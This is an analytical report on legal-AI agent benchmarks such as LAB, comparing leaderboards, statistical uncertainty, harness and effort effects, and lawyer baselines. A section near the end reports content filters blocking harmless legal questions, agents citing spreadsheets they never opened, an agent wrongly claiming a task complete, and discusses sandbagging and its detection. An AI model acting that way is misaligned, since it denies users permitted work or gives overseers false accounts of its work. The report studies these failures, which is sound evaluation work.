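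Artificial Analysis' top score fell from 14.2% in July to 9.4% in October, although the October agents were newer. In between, the company began giving zero to any task with a material hallucination, replaced its single judge with three, and adopted Harvey's revised tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 14.2% under the July rules, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scores 7.2% under the current ones. The hallucination rule explains part of that drop, but the share of criteria met, which the rule does not affect, also fell, from 93.6% to 91.0%. So the new judges or the revised criteria are probably stricter too, unless Fable 5.2 is worse at this work than Fable 5.

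### Have agents improved since May?

Agents have almost certainly improved, but the size of the improvement is less certain than the jump from 7.1% to 27.1% suggests. Some of the rise could come from Harvey's repair of the private tasks. If the 17 impossible criteria had all been in different tasks, agents could have passed only 103 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 would have completed about 8.5 of those, or 8.3% instead of 7.1%. So the repair would add about one point to the score of a model at that level, if agents complete the repaired tasks as often as the others.

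Vals AI also fixed the harness. When an agent's working memory fills up, the software now summarises the earlier steps, where before the run failed. It also prompts a model to continue if it stops without formally submitting its work. These fixes probably helped some models a good deal. They may have done little for the strongest, because Artificial Analysis' harness already summarised long runs in July, and Claude Fable 5 scored within a point of the figure that Harvey had obtained without that feature.

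The clearest evidence of progress comes from comparing successive models on the same version of the same leaderboard. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Between the two models, the score rose from 8.6% to 15.0% on Artificial Analysis' version 1.1 and from 7.08% to 16.25% on Vals AI's version 1.1. The two testers used different harnesses and judges, and both found that the newer model completed roughly twice as many tasks. But they used the same 120 tasks, so if those tasks suit the newer model, both leaderboards would exaggerate its gain.

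### The same model on two leaderboards

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both run Harvey's private tasks without internet access, but almost everything else about their tests differs, as Artificial Analysis explains in its methodology.

| | Vals AI, version 1.1 | Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Harvey's, with Vals AI's fixes | Its own, called Stirrup |
| Tools | Harvey's six tools and three skills for Office files | Code execution, plus an image viewer for models that can use one |
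| File names | Harvey's rule, which accepts a close match | Exact match only |
| Judges | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| What the judges know about the assignment | Its title, under Harvey's method | Its title and full instruction |
| Unfinished work | A prompt to continue if the model stops early | Zero if the agent gives up or reaches 200 turns |
| Invented statements | No separate check | One material hallucination sets the task to zero |

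Comparing the six models that appear on both boards shows how much this matters. Vals AI's scores for Qwen 4 Max, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 date from 19 November, and its scores for the other three date from 30 October.

| Model | Vals AI | Material hallucinations per task | Vals AI score, reduced for hallucinations | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.33% | 0.62 | 12.6% | 13.1% |
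| Qwen 4 Max | 21.25% | 0.36 | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | 0.74 | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 0.06 | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.08% | 0.03 | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 0.75 | 2.4% | 7.2% |

Qwen 4 Max leads GPT-6.2 Astra by five points on Vals AI's leaderboard but trails it by more than five on Artificial Analysis's. Muse Wonder Full and Grok 4.7 score nearly 50% lower on Artificial Analysis than on Vals AI, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores only about one point lower.

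The fourth column is a rough estimate of how much of this comes from the hallucination rule. It takes Vals AI's score and removes the tasks that the rule would have failed. If hallucinations fall on tasks at random, then

share of tasks with no hallucination = e^(−average hallucinations per task)

For Muse Wonder Full, e^(−0.62) is 0.54, and 54% of 23.33% gives an estimate of 12.6%, compared with the 13.1% Artificial Analysis found. The estimate is within two points of Artificial Analysis's score for four of the six models, so the rule on invented statements can account for most of the disagreement between the leaderboards.

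The hallucination rule is probably not the whole explanation, even for those four. Agents also met slightly fewer criteria in Artificial Analysis's tests than in Vals AI's. Muse Wonder Full met 96.13% for Vals AI and 95.5% for Artificial Analysis, and Grok 4.7 met 93.7% and 92.8%. Near the top of the scale, small drops like these can greatly reduce the share of finished tasks. If misses cluster as Argon's did, a fall from 96.3% to 95.5% of criteria cuts that share from about 27% to about 20%. The estimate still comes out close, perhaps because hallucinations tend to occur in tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. The rule would then lower scores by less than the formula implies, and the harness and the judges would account for the rest of the gap.

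Claude Fable 5.2 is the clearest exception. With 0.75 hallucinations per task, it should lose about half its score under the rule, but it does better on Artificial Analysis' board than on Vals AI's. Artificial Analysis lists it at the highest effort setting, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because it still scored 6.4% at the medium setting. Artificial Analysis' plain set of tools may suit Fable better. When Harvey ran models on APEX-Agents in its own harness in August, Fable 5's score rose by 7.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 4.2%, so a change of harness can help one model and hurt another. The scores also represent very few tasks, since 5.00% of 120 tasks is six and 7.2% is between eight and nine.

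Muse Spark 1.3 is the extreme case. It met 96.0% of criteria but scored 8.9% because it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. Argon met almost the same share of criteria in Vals AI's evaluation and completed about 27% of tasks without the hallucination rule. If Muse Spark would also have completed about 27% without the rule, only about a third of its otherwise perfect work was free of material hallucinations.

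The two boards' top scores are about six points apart, but they are not directly comparable. Gemini 4 Argon is not in Artificial Analysis' top 15, so either the company had not tested it by 3 December or it scored less than 6.4%. Astra for Law appears to be the entry that Artificial Analysis marks as having an integrated legal search index, which the general models lack. The best general model on that board, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 15.0%.

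In August, Harvey chose Vals AI's scores for other companies' models because it found that they tracked its own method more closely. That makes Vals AI's scores easier to compare with Harvey's, but it doesn't show that they measure agents' legal work more accurately. Accounts of Harvey's method also differ. Vals AI describes two judges per submission, while Artificial Analysis describes one.

### How much of a ranking is luck?

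If Harvey had written a different set of 120 tasks of the same kind, every agent would have completed a few more or a few fewer. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of tasks completed and n is the number of tasks. For Argon's score of 27% on 120 tasks, the standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 120), or about four percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side, so the result is compatible with a true rate from 19% to 35%. Averaging two judges narrows this range slightly if they often disagree. Grading thousands of criteria does not narrow it much, because the score counts completed tasks, not individual criteria.

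A comparison between two agents is even less certain, because both scores contain error. Argon leads the second-placed agent, which scored 25.00%, by only 2.1 points, and the standard error of that gap is 5.7 points if the errors are unrelated. A rival has to trail Argon by about ten points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. On the 30 October board, Argon is therefore not clearly ahead of any of the next six agents, the last of which is Mistral Large 4 at 17.50%.

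Chance alone would also produce about this much spread among the seven agents. Their scores average 21.8% and run from 17.50% to 27.08%. Seven equally good agents, each with a true rate of 21.8% and independent errors, would typically score between about 17% and 27%.

This doesn't show that the seven agents are equal. They all attempted the same tasks, so an easy set would have been easy for everyone, and the differences between agents are more reliable than this calculation assumes. How much more reliable depends on which tasks each agent completed. Argon's score is equivalent to about 32 tasks and Grok 4.7's to 22. If 15 of these were the same, Argon alone completed 17 tasks and Grok alone completed 7. A fair coin tossed 24 times gives a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If they had 20 tasks in common, the split would be 12 to 2, and a coin would give one at least that uneven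 only about 1% of the time. Readers therefore need results for each task to judge how strong the evidence for a difference is.

The leader's score is also likely to overstate its ability. The agent that ranks first out of 33 is probably both good and somewhat lucky with these tasks, so its score would be more likely to fall than to rise on a new set.

Artificial Analysis' board has the same problem. The company runs each LAB task only once, so it does not average out the luck of a single attempt, as it does for APEX-Agents by running each task three times. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 13.3% at its "high" effort setting but 12.8% at the setting above it, which is most likely noise. In October, DoNews reported that Grok 4.7 had beaten Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3, but its lead over Muse Spark was only two verdicts. Three judges and 120 tasks produce 360 verdicts, of which Grok's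 9.4% is 34 and Muse Spark's 8.9% is 32.

The larger gaps are unlikely to be noise. On Vals AI's board, Argon's lead over Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 9.17%, is almost four times the standard error of the difference. On Artificial Analysis' board, Astra for Law's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is about three times the standard error, but its 5.8-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is only slightly more than one standard error. Every agent almost certainly fails most of the tasks, because even the top of Argon's range is only 35%.

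### Is one model better at one area of law?

In May, Grupen and colleagues sorted practice areas into three groups of equal size and reported a different leading model in each. GPT-5.5 led on regulated industries and emerging companies, Claude Opus 4.7 on corporate transactions and funds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on privacy, tax and private clients. The researchers connected the pattern to how each model works. For example, GPT-5.5 searched the files more than the others, and the group it led relied more on research.

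There was little evidence for this, because the models passed so few tasks. Of 120 tasks, Opus 4.7 passed about 8.5 (7.1%), Sonnet 4.6 about 6.5 (5.4%) and GPT-5.5 about 2.5 (2.1%), where half a task means that one of two judges passed it. GPT-5.5's lead in its best group therefore depends on at most 2.5 tasks. If the three groups cover all 120 tasks, each has 40, and two more successes for Opus 4.7 in that group could have changed the leader.

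GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks overall than the other models but still led one of the three groups of practice areas. That would be unusual if each model were equally good in all areas, so it is some evidence that models have different strengths. But Grupen and colleagues do not explain whether they chose the groups before or after they saw the scores. The 24 practice areas can be divided into three groups in many ways, and someone who tried enough of them would find one with a different leader in each group.

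Artificial Analysis breaks its scores down further, into all 24 areas with five tasks each. A score for one area can move only in steps of one-fifteenth, or 6.7 points, and its standard error is about 18 points when the true rate is 20%. An agent with exactly a 20% chance of completing every task would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five tasks in an area and a 26% chance of completing at least two. Across 24 areas, it would score zero in about eight and 40% or more in about six, so it would appear to have strong and weak areas even though its ability was the same in all of them.

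The company's colour coding makes these differences look larger. Each area has its own scale, with green for the highest score among the models shown and red for the lowest. In an area where every model did badly, one judge's verdict on one task can be the difference between green and red.

Vals AI instead reports averages over all the models it tested. Agents did best in energy and natural resources, completing 30.6% of tasks, and in healthcare and life sciences, completing 23.0%. The mean of the 33 scores on its October board is about 12%. With so many agents, one agent's luck hardly affects the average, so these particular energy tasks are clearly easier for today's agents than most of LAB.

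It is unclear whether energy law is easier for the agents, because the result rests on five tasks and some LAB tasks are much easier than others. Suppose the share of agents completing a task varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, a guess that fits an average as low as 12%. Then, even if every area of law were equally hard, the highest of 24 five-task averages would be about 29% just because of which tasks were chosen.

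Vals AI's other measure, the share of criteria met, also suggests that the differences are between tasks rather than fields of law. Agents met the largest share in corporate mergers and acquisitions (94.9%), intellectual property (94.4%), and data privacy and cybersecurity (93.7%), but none of these was among the two areas where they completed the most tasks. If agents were simply better at certain kinds of law, the two lists should overlap more. One or two tasks with short rubrics, or with few traps in the files, could put an area at the top of one list and not the other.

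Within an area, models differ little in the share of criteria they meet, and the difference sometimes results from a single oversight. In corporate governance, Gemini 4 Argon met 97.9% of criteria and Muse Wonder Full met 94.7%. With five tasks of about 55 criteria each, that gap is about nine of roughly 275 criteria. In the Crestview rubric, one missed issue accounted for four to nine criteria, so one or two missed issues could explain the gap.

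Grupen and colleagues concluded from their three groups that no single model is enough for legal work and that the best products will use several from the start. This conclusion suits Harvey, whose products already run on models from more than one company. It may still be right, because models do differ in how they search, draft and revise. But a firm cannot use these scores to choose a model for its tax work, and all three models that led in May now have successors.

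LAB's public tasks could give a better answer because there are about 52 for each practice area, ten times as many as in the private set. That would reduce the standard error for one area from about 18 points to between five and six. But developers can train models on the public tasks, so a sound comparison would need roughly 50 new private tasks in each area a firm cares about, with every model attempting all of them under the same rules.

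## When an agent fails, does it lack the ability?

Every agent on the leaderboards fails most of LAB's tasks, and these failures can have different causes. Suppose an agent's Crestview report earns no credit for the Pinnacle licence. The model may be unable to recognise that the loss of exclusivity matters. It may have that ability, but the harness or settings kept it from using it. Or the report may explain the point in a Word comment that the judge could not read, which would be a fault in the test.

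To show that the setup caused a failure, researchers can change the setup, keep the same model and see whether the agent now succeeds. To show that the test caused it, someone has to check the criterion against the files. Inability is the hardest explanation to establish because the other two have to be ruled out first.

### What the failed documents lacked

Geng and Liu ran GPT-5.5 on all 1,251 public tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. The model failed 15,171 criteria, about a fifth of the total. They sorted these failures by the reasons the judge gave.

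| What was missing or wrong | Share of failed criteria |
|---|---|
| A fact, party or event from the files | 23.1% |
| An amount, date, threshold or formula | 16.5% |
| A legal rule or condition | 9.6% |
| The right type of document, or a required section | 8.5% |
| A source, issue or clause that the agent had to cover | 6.2% |
| How serious a problem is, or whom it affects | 4.1% |
| A reference to the source | 4.0% |
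| A recommended next step | 3.4% |
| A comparison of related documents | 0.1% |
| Unclassified | 24.5% |

A program did the sorting by keyword, so the shares are rough. It searched for words about amounts and dates before words about related documents, so a wrong total across several contracts would count as a number problem. The 0.1% is therefore not evidence that agents are good at combining documents.

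In all five runs that Geng and Liu describe in detail, the agent opened every file in the folder and still left out points that the rubric required. For a memo on loan covenants, it read all seven files but omitted the formula for EBITDA, two caps (15% and $7.5 million) and how a set of subordinated notes tightened the calculation. An agent can notice that last point only by reading the notes together with the other loan documents.

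In two of the five runs, the agent went wrong much earlier. Asked to summarise the findings of an arbitration award, it summarised the wrong one, with different parties and arbitrators. In the assignment on transfers of personal data, it analysed the wrong decision. After a mistake like that, the agent fails a large part of the rubric at once.

Agents also did worse as the folders grew longer. Geng and Liu gave a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, a ready-made summary of every file, but it still did worse as the folders grew. The summaries hurt performance most on assignments that depended on individual facts, because the agent relied on the summary instead of using it to find the right page.

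### Conflicting law, conditions and deadlines

Every model that Vals AI has tested on legal research does worse on questions that require it to reconcile conflicting or overlapping authorities, as when an employee works in two states whose courts treat non-compete clauses differently. On *Legal Research Bench* in August 2026, each model scored between 6 and 17 points lower on these questions than on the others, and the gap across all models was 11 points.

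Reconciliation questions are probably harder for agents even after accounting for rubric length, which could also make them harder to pass. In the *Legal Research Bench* paper, which covers 13 somewhat older models, agents answered 20.4% of these questions correctly and 29.9% of the rest, so the odds of a correct answer were 0.60 times as high. After adjusting for rubric length, number of sources and area of law, the figure was 0.68, with a 95% range from about 0.48 to 0.96, where 1 would mean no difference. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. Questions about whether a rule is still good law were no harder than average, so agents have more trouble weighing authorities against one another than checking whether a rule is out of date.

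Calculations go wrong for a similar reason. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) had four models apply contract terms to 400 events each and used an LLM judge to classify their mistakes. In 71% of the errors, the model lost track of how one condition or value depended on another. Arithmetic errors averaged less than one per model. Suppose a delivery contract gives the customer a credit for lateness, but only if the customer complained within ten days, no storm caused the delay and the yearly cap still has room. The hard part is working out which conditions apply, because the multiplication at the end is easy and a LAB agent can do it in code.

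Models get legal deadlines wrong in different ways. According to *Time as Structure* (2026), smaller models chose the wrong starting event, missed the convention that makes a time limit expire a day early, and sometimes invented a date that was not in the file. One model reached the correct deadline through two errors that cancelled each other out. The strongest model got most of the arithmetic right but could still give a final deadline that contradicted its own calculations.

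### Invented and misapplied sources

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, wrote and collected 3,414 questions on Chinese law and had an LLM judge examine each agent's whole run as well as its final answer. Of the 27 types of error they distinguish, 19 concern the law and the facts, such as citing a statute that does not exist, citing a real one for something it does not provide, ignoring an exception or giving the wrong deadline. The other eight concern how the agent worked, such as concluding too early or misreading what a tool returned.

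Even the best combination of model and harness, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one of these errors in 89% of its runs. That figure overstates how often agents go wrong on ordinary questions, because Zhou and colleagues kept a question with a fixed answer only if six other models had each failed it in all four attempts. They also use "hallucination" for all 27 types of error, so a skipped step counts as much as an invented statute.

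On questions with a fixed answer, 68% of the runs that reached the correct answer contained an error of law or fact, and 37% contained an error of process. LAB's judges grade only the finished document, so a report with the right figure can pass even if the reasoning behind it is faulty. A lawyer who applied the same reasoning to another contract might get the wrong figure.

The errors also came in groups. Wrong deadlines and wrong advice about remedies occurred together 2.82 times as often as they would have if unrelated. This is further evidence that one misunderstanding can cause several failures, as it seems to in LAB.

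On Legal Research Bench, 4.3% of runs met every criterion but still failed because a cited link was invalid or did not lead to the authority that the agent had named. Three agents failed the question about the leased trailers in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight sound authorities but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 after 174 tool calls but cited nothing. Grok 4.3 never searched the database of court decisions and earned 76% of the available weight. A partner could use Claude's answer after a small addition, but would have to find authority for everything in Kimi's.

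Small gaps of the first kind do not explain most failures. About 41% of the failed answers in the paper missed at least one criterion with the highest weight, which the lawyers reserved for points such as the central legal conclusion.

### Do agents fail because they do not check their drafts?

When Grupen and colleagues published LAB's first scores in May 2026, they also sorted every step of the agents' runs into six actions: read, search, execute (run code), write, validate (check a draft) and edit. They looked for sequences of actions that were associated with higher or lower all-pass rates. The last column of the table below converts each difference in all-pass rate into a number of tasks, assuming a set of 120.

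| What the agent did | Difference in all-pass rate (points) | Equivalent in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Revised the draft after checking it | +1.5 | 1.8 more |
| Checked the draft | +0.8 | 1.0 more |
| Covered over 90% of the documents before drafting | +0.4 | 0.5 more |
| Searched the files, used code for analysis, or returned to the sources after drafting | +0.3 each | 0.4 more |
| Made five or more tool calls in one turn | −0.5 | 0.6 fewer |
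| Drafted without checking or revising | −1.2 | 1.4 fewer |

Grupen and colleagues point out that the habits that went with passing resemble those of a competent associate, but the figures don't show that the habits caused the passes. Claude Opus 4.7 checked and revised its work more visibly than the other models and also had the highest score. If it passed more tasks because it is a better model, revision would appear to help even if it made no difference. Task difficulty could also explain the link, since an agent may finish its draft with room left to revise on an easy assignment but run out of working memory first on a hard one.

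The differences also rest on very few successes. The five models that Grupen and colleagues ranked passed between 0.8% and 7.1% of tasks, or about 24 passes in 600 runs in total. If agents revised their drafts in half of those runs, a difference of 1.5 points would amount to four or five passes. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The differences of 0.3 points are too small to distinguish from chance.

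A better test is to add a review step without changing the model that does the work. Fireworks AI, a company that trains and hosts open models and works with Harvey on LAB, has run two such experiments on 100 of the public tasks. In *Open-source agents with frontier advisors* (2026), the open model GLM 5.1 did the work and could ask Claude Opus 4.7 for advice, which it did 0.83 times per task on average. GLM 5.1 completed 12 tasks alone and 18 with Opus 4.7 as its adviser, while Opus 4.7 alone completed 14. The 100 tasks cost $368 with the combination and $954 with Opus 4.7 alone.

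When Fireworks AI repeated identical runs, the results typically varied by about 2.5 tasks, so a lead of 18 to 14 could be luck. The lead over GLM 5.1 alone is somewhat less likely to be luck.

A follow-up by Fireworks AI tested whether the reviewer has to be a stronger model. GLM-5.2 completed 12% of the tasks both without a reviewer and when it reviewed its own work, and its score rose by four points when Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed it. Kimi K2.6, another open model, completed 8% without a reviewer, 6% with GLM-5.2 as its reviewer and 9% with Opus. These differences are all small enough to be noise, but GLM-5.2's reviews of its own work also did not help on two programming tests, where reviews by Opus raised the score.

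Self-review may therefore do little for these models, because a model that missed the Pinnacle licence while drafting is likely to miss it again while checking. If so, the model could not recognise what its draft lacked, and telling it to check would not help. Stronger models may be better at finding their own mistakes, but Grupen and colleagues' figures are not enough to tell.

### The same model in a different setup

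Other experiments change the harness. In the Stanford student project that graded LAB with a cheaper judge, the students ran a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 188 public tasks. It met 40.3% of the criteria in Harvey's harness. The students then built a harness that classified each assignment, tied every finding to a source, made the model write structured notes before drafting, and sent faulty drafts back for repair. In this harness, the same model met 69.1% of the criteria without further training.

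So the model was able to meet more than a quarter of all the criteria but failed them in Harvey's harness. Even so, it completed none of the 188 tasks in either harness. When the students gave the new harness to GPT-5.5, its rate fell from 85.5% to 75.6%. They had tuned the harness on the small model, and the extra structure apparently hindered the stronger one.

Geng and Liu improved the results of stronger models with Parthenon, a system that adds instruction files, reference lists of legal rules and deadlines, and small programs that compare every number and date in a draft with the sources. With it, GPT-5.5 met 89.9% of criteria instead of 79.8%, and completed 137 of the 1,251 tasks instead of 47. Missing facts fell from 4.7% of all criteria to 2.7%, and missing legal rules from 2.0% to 0.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also improved, from 82.8% to 90.2% of criteria, but completed only 150 tasks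 instead of 148.

Geng and Liu tested their own system, which has a separate instruction file for each of the 1,251 tasks. They had a model rewrite anything in the files that might give away an answer. Still, part of the gain may come from advice that closely fits one assignment, and a firm with a new kind of assignment would not have a file for it.

In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem by testing on new tasks. They let an agent practise on 150 of the 250 LAB tasks set in the imaginary law firm and write instructions for itself, then tested it on the other 100. With the model unchanged, the instructions raised the share of test tasks completed from 30% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% for Qwen3.8-Flash. The 55% may be too high, because it comes from the second version of the instructions. The first version scored higher on the practice tasks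 but only 48% on the test tasks.

In one test question, the agent had to find the firm's most recent signed merger agreement with a no-shop clause, which stops a seller from seeking other buyers. Without the instructions, Qwen3.8-Flash found clauses headed "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation" but accepted only a clause headed "No-Shop", so it chose a deal signed on 20 May 2025. With the instructions, it judged each clause by its effect and found a later deal, signed on 16 June. From the first answer alone, a lawyer might have concluded that the model did not understand no-shop clauses.

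Another question was which of the firm's intellectual property matters had ended in a settlement. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first included an employment dispute because it involved trade secrets. Once instructed to check which practice group had handled each matter, it left the dispute out. A new associate could make the same mistake until someone explained how the firm files its work.

When a task depends on the law, an agent's tools matter as much as its instructions. On Legal Research Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 42.9% of the questions correctly with search tools and 8.7% without them. Across 13 models, accuracy fell by an average of 22.5 points without the tools. LAB agents work offline, so they can fail a criterion about a statute that they could easily have looked up with search tools.

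In LexAgentHallu, Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in three harnesses. The share of runs with an error of process ranged from 46% to 67%, while the share with an error of law or fact stayed at 90% to 91%. The second share had little room to move, but a finer measure also varied more for process. Of the types of error possible in each run, the agent made 17% to 26% of the process types and 28% to 30% of the law and fact types. These harnesses seem to have changed how the agent worked much more than what it understood about the law.

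#### Reasoning effort

Most recent models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before they act. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6.2 Astra on LAB's private tasks at four effort levels.

| Effort | Tasks completed | Criteria met | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.1% | 90.5% | $2.49 |
| High | 13.3% | 92.5% | $3.86 |
| Extra high | 12.8% | 92.7% | $4.31 |
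| Maximum | 15.0% | 93.8% | $6.35 |

The rise from 8.1% to 15.0% is about eight tasks out of 120. Each effort setting had only one run, but the share of criteria met rose at every step, so the improvement is probably real. At medium effort, the model failed to do some work that it was able to do. A published score for "GPT-6.2 Astra" is therefore hard to interpret without the effort setting.

Running an agent at a higher effort setting does not reliably prevent failure. Claude Fable 5.2 completed only about one more task at maximum effort than at medium, while its cost per task rose from $9.67 to $39.84. On ten especially hard LAB tasks, Geng and Liu found that GPT-5.5 did better at high effort than at medium, but worse at the top setting than at high. On a few tasks, the top setting cut the share of criteria met by more than half because the agent spent the extra effort on a mistaken approach.

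### Refusals, early stops and deliberate failure

A model might also be able to do a task but decline it. Safeguards against dangerous requests can wrongly block legal work, which often deals with fraud, sanctions or violence. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5 with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback for requests Fable 5 did not handle. The fallback took over on one task out of 120, which lowered Fable 5's score by less than one percentage point at most. The current entries for Fable 5.2 also have a fallback label, but it does not show how often the fallback took over.

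Ordinary, harmless commercial questions can also set off a content filter. Vals AI published sample answers to the question about the leased refrigerated trailers, but none from Claude Sonnet 5, because its provider's filter blocked the output. This single case doesn't show that such blocks are common, but in a scored run a block would probably look the same as a wrong answer.

Agents sometimes stop before finishing the work, and Vals AI addresses this by prompting them to continue. It has not published scores from runs that differ only in that prompt, so the prompt's effect on the results is unknown.

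An agent can also stop early because it misjudges what the assignment involves. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes two legal tasks in which an agent running on Claude could consult other agents that held relevant information. In one, it had to prepare a litigation hold notice, which tells staff to preserve documents for a lawsuit. It contacted none of the four colleagues available, wrongly stating that they had "no role in this deliverable", and recorded the task as complete. It scored 0.75. In the other, a review of an employee handbook, it contacted neither of two colleagues and scored 0.87.

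More troublingly, Geng and Liu found that agents in some LAB runs cited spreadsheets they had never opened. A partner who saw a spreadsheet in the list of sources would assume that the agent had checked it. But a false citation does not show that the model could have done better and chose not to, because it may have lost track of what it had read.

A model may deliberately perform below its ability, which is often called sandbagging. The studies of LAB, Legal Research Bench and LexAgentHallu report no cases of it, but they were not designed to detect it. Gains from more effort, better tools and better instructions don't show whether a model was sandbagging, because a model that wasn't would improve in the same way. Researchers would need other evidence, such as scores that fall when a model has a reason to appear weak.

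### When the test is at fault

When Harvey repaired the private LAB tasks, it dealt with 17 impossible criteria and one source document that did not match its task. An agent that read that document carefully would have reported the wrong facts and failed, no matter how capable the model was.

Software caused other failures. Until Vals AI fixed the problem, LAB's judges could not see tracked changes, so they could fail good work or pass bad work when checking whether an agent had struck out a clause. Vals AI also found that images an agent opened reached the model as unreadable text. It limited the size of a single tool result because one huge result can fill an agent's working memory.

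The 250 tasks set in the imaginary law firm have similar problems. Zhu and colleagues found 46 criteria, in 30 of the tasks, that conflicted with the assignment or the documents. One accepted only an internal memo as proof of a fact, although the signed agreement recorded the same fact. Others listed the matters a correct answer should contain but left out some that qualified. After they corrected these criteria and rescored their agents, most scores rose by up to four points. They had their own system to promote and decided themselves which criteria were wrong, but they left the other 220 tasks unchanged and reported results under both the original and corrected criteria.

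Thirty tasks out of 250 is 12%. As in the private set, faults on that scale lower weak agents' scores only a little, but if all 30 tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score only 88%.

Developers could find many such faults by listing the criteria that every agent fails. If none of the 44 models on Vals AI's leaderboard ever meets a criterion, that criterion is either wrong or too hard for all current models. A lawyer would then need to check only that short list against the files.

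Some disputed answers are not clearly faults. In the deadline study, all four models drew the boundary of one continuing course of conduct in the same way, and their answer differed from the tribunal's by 206 days. *Time as Structure* treats this as a difference of legal judgment. The tribunal's view decided the case, but a careful lawyer advising the client beforehand might have shared the models' view. The study's materials also leaked a hint about one answer. Two models calculated that a claim was too late, then concluded the opposite because of what the judgment in the file seemed to imply. The final answers on that case measured how far a model relied on the hint as well as whether it could count days.

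### What a low score supports

A low score is good evidence about an agent, meaning a model run in a particular harness at a particular effort setting. If GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort completes 8.1% of LAB's private tasks, a firm that gives it similar assignments in the same setup can expect nearly every document to need some correction by LAB's standard. This holds whatever the reason for the failures, as long as the criteria are sound.

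A low score alone does not show that a model lacks the ability to do the work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 30% of the test tasks without instructions and 55% with them. Its weights were the same both times, so the lower score understated what the model could do. In general, a score shows the least a model can do, unless luck or answers it had already seen raised the score.

A poor setup also doesn't explain most of the failures. No agent completed more than 18% of LAB's original tasks in the experiments with different harnesses, advisers and effort settings. Many of those experiments used models that now have successors, and nobody has combined all the improvements in one agent. But if setup were the main cause of failure, at least one of these changes should have raised the completion rate much more.

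The evidence for inability is strongest when a failure persists across several different setups and a lawyer has confirmed that the criterion is fair. The difficulty with conflicting authority nearly meets this standard, since every model has it and the length of the rubric doesn't explain it, but all of those models used the same research tools. A firm can test a single failure in a similar way. If an agent overlooks the Pinnacle licence, the firm can run it again at a higher effort setting, with an instruction to list every contract and state what each one gives the buyer after the sale. If the agent now finds the licence, the firm needs better instructions. If it still misses the licence after several attempts, and a stronger model finds it, the first model probably cannot do that part of the work.

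## How does agents' work compare with lawyers' own?

Suppose the associate wrote the Crestview report herself from the same 19 files and 24-word instruction, and LAB's judges marked it against the same 57 criteria. She might overlook one deadline or leave out one issue's severity rating, and score zero like most agents. Her results over many such tasks would give a human baseline, the score lawyers get on the same tasks under the same grading. Without one, nobody can tell whether an agent that completes 25% of tasks does better or worse than an associate's first draft.

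*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a paper on the market for legal services, cites the leading model's one-quarter pass rate in Vals AI's October run as evidence that AI is still unreliable on long assignments. It suggests this unreliability as one possible reason why companies have not moved much more legal work in-house. The model is unreliable by LAB's standard, but a company choosing between an agent and an outside law firm would also want to know how often the firm's lawyers meet that standard.

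No one appears to have published a score for lawyers on LAB's tasks. Harvey promised baseline results for agents when it launched the benchmark, and it and the outside testers have published only agents' results. The cost of lawyers' time may be one reason. If a LAB task took a lawyer six hours, one attempt at each of the 120 private tasks would take 720 hours, or about four months of full-time work. A fair baseline would need several lawyers to attempt each task, since one lawyer may be unusually careful or careless.

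Other studies have measured lawyers against AI, on different tasks and in different ways.

### Lawyers and AI products on the same questions

In February 2025, Vals AI published the first Vals Legal AI Report, which tested lawyers and four legal AI products on seven kinds of task. Law firms, most of them among the largest in the US, supplied the questions, the model answers and the points a correct answer had to contain. Cognia Law, a legal services company, recruited "average" independent lawyers with suitable skills. The lawyers received the questions as if from an ordinary client, with the same instructions and documents as the AI products, and had two weeks to reply. They did not know they were in a study. An LLM judge marked each required point as pass or fail, and Vals AI then reviewed the failing marks.

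| Task | Questions | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a document | 30 | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summarise a document | 20 | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Answer questions about a court transcript | 30 | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Extract terms from documents | 30 | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Write a chronology | 10 | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Amend or review contract wording | 20 | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey) |
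| Find facts in US companies' public filings | 100 | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

The four-point gap on extraction is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The gaps on questions about documents and on summaries are much too large for that. On contract wording, Harvey's score is 59.4% in Vals AI's text but 65.0% in its table, and the lawyers scored higher than either figure.

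Many of the points the lawyers lost were for leaving out detail. When asked whether a contract could be ended for breach, they correctly said yes but didn't mention that the party at fault sometimes had time to fix the breach first. All four AI products mentioned this. A client on the phone might have been satisfied with the lawyers' answer, and would have asked if she wanted more.

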